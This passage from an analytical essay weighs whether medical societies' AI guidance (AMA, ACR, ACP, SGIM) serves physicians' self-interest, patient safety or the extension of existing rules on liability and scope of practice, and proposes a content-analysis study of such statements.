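The AMA's reply deserves some weight. Physicians have final authority over which drugs they prescribe, yet the manufacturer is responsible for a contaminated batch. Whyte argued that holding physicians fully responsible would treat AI differently from any other medical product, and that they would respond by using it as little as possible. The AMA has also held since 2019 that liability belongs with whoever can best prevent the harm, so it didn't invent the principle for this dispute. The principle is reasonable,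 though it also benefits physicians when the fault lies in software they can't inspect.

### Evidence against the self-interest reading

The ACR's practice parameter places liability on practices and end-users. A society that wanted only to protect its members would have left that out. Accepting liability could still help members keep their work, since a specialty that refused to answer for AI's errors would have a weak claim to control that work. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory of self-interest hard to refute, because both avoiding and accepting liability would count as evidence for it.

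In its parameter, the American College of Radiology asks members to do a great deal of work, from governance meetings to local testing and monitoring. None of this brings in patients, and some of it would delay tools that radiologists want. Large departments can do this work more easily than small ones, so the parameter may favor some members over others. The American College of Physicians' advice not to fill the time that AI saves with extra appointments could reduce internists' income. The American Medical Association called for disclosure to patients, although physicians in its own survey showed little enthusiasm for it.

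The clearest counterexample comes from general internal medicine. In SGIM's position statement, Crowe, Shah and colleagues (2024) asked clinicians to consider how AI could improve team care "by expanding scope of practice." They thought AI might let advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, do more of the work of internal medicine. They also raised the possibility that generative AI could deliver some preventive and chronic care on its own. The AMA campaigns against expanding these providers' scope of practice, and its 2026 policy would not allow AI to deliver such care without a physician's direction.

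SGIM's reason was access to care, which it called critically limited. Its writers worked for universities, hospitals and health systems, so they had less to lose from competition than a physician who owns a practice. Their openness might therefore reflect different interests rather than an absence of them. Crowe and colleagues also set limits. They told health care organizations to resist replacing people with technology, and they didn't want physicians to become supervisors of AI. Still, two bodies that represent internists took nearly opposite positions on scope of practice, so "physicians' self-interest" is too crude to explain either position.

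Patients' and physicians' interests also sometimes coincide. When an insurer's software wrongly denies a scan, the patient goes without it and the physician loses time on an appeal, so the AMA's rules on insurers help both. *High hopes for "Deep Medicine"?* (2025) discusses the cardiologist Eric Topol's hope that physicians will organize politically for longer conversations with patients, which would also improve physicians' working lives. The paper endorses that hope but expresses doubt that a demoralized profession can win. On that view, the danger is that physicians will defend their interests too weakly.

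### How much existing rules explain

The third explanation accounts best for the everyday safeguards. Radiologists adapted the tests they used for detection software, pathologists turned to laboratory validation, and the AMA reused its 2019 principle on liability. The explanation also predicts where the guidance is weakest. Radiology's parameter has no method for testing a drafted report, and pathology has adopted almost nothing on text, because neither field had a suitable older rule. Societies would probably have put more effort into those gaps if they had started from the risks to patients, and they would have had no reason to leave them open if they had mainly wanted control.

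Existing law is also part of the reason the societies insist on physicians. Utah had to waive some of its rules before the pilot could start, and the AMA could cite the statute to defend Washington's position on licenses.

But medical licensing laws resulted from earlier contests over who may treat patients, in which physicians' associations took a leading part. Abbott would call these laws settlements. A society that only extends them to AI also extends its members' jurisdiction, so the second and third explanations often can't be distinguished until someone proposes changing the law. The AMA has responded to such proposals by seeking new laws that keep physicians in charge, which goes beyond applying existing ones.

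### What the documents cannot show

Nobody appears to have published a content analysis of medical societies' AI statements, in which researchers classify every recommendation by fixed rules and count the results. *AI Through Ethical Lenses* studies guidelines for AI in health care, but it uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how texts frame their subject, and does not aim to map the guidelines' content systematically. *Analysis of the Political Viewpoint of Policy Statements From Professional Medical Organizations* (Knudsen, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to classify the political viewpoint of statements from six organizations, including ACP and the American Psychiatric Association. It did not study AI policy, but researchers could adapt its method to recommendations on AI.

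A useful study would collect every approved AI statement from physicians', nurses' and patients' organizations. For each recommendation, two people who didn't know its source would record who gains authority, who bears the cost and whether evidence could relax the rule. If physicians' societies restricted AI to physicians far more often than the other groups did for the same task, that would support the control explanation. The researchers would have to account for coordination between societies. According to the American Medical Association's *AMA AI Specialty Collaborative*, 21 specialty societies have worked together on AI policy since 2024, so 21 similar recommendations might reflect a single shared position.

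Even a good count of who benefits would not show what anyone intended. Many people work on a statement, and a delegate worried about patients can vote the same way as one worried about income. Societies sometimes discuss their own interests frankly, but usually in documents meant for each other. The Council of Medical Specialty Societies (CMSS, 2025) advised its members on the risks that AI poses to the societies themselves, and suggested that they could warn AI companies of aggressive legal action over copyright. A society would be unlikely to include such reasoning in guidance on patient care, even if it had influenced the guidance.

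Interviews with the drafters and records of rejected proposals would help, although people don't always know their own motives. How the societies act over time may be better evidence. If an independent evaluation found that Utah's system renewed prescriptions at least as safely as physicians do, and that fewer patients ran out of medicine, ACP's stated conditions would commit it to reconsider, at least on the looser meaning of oversight, but the AMA's policy would not require the AMA to do so.
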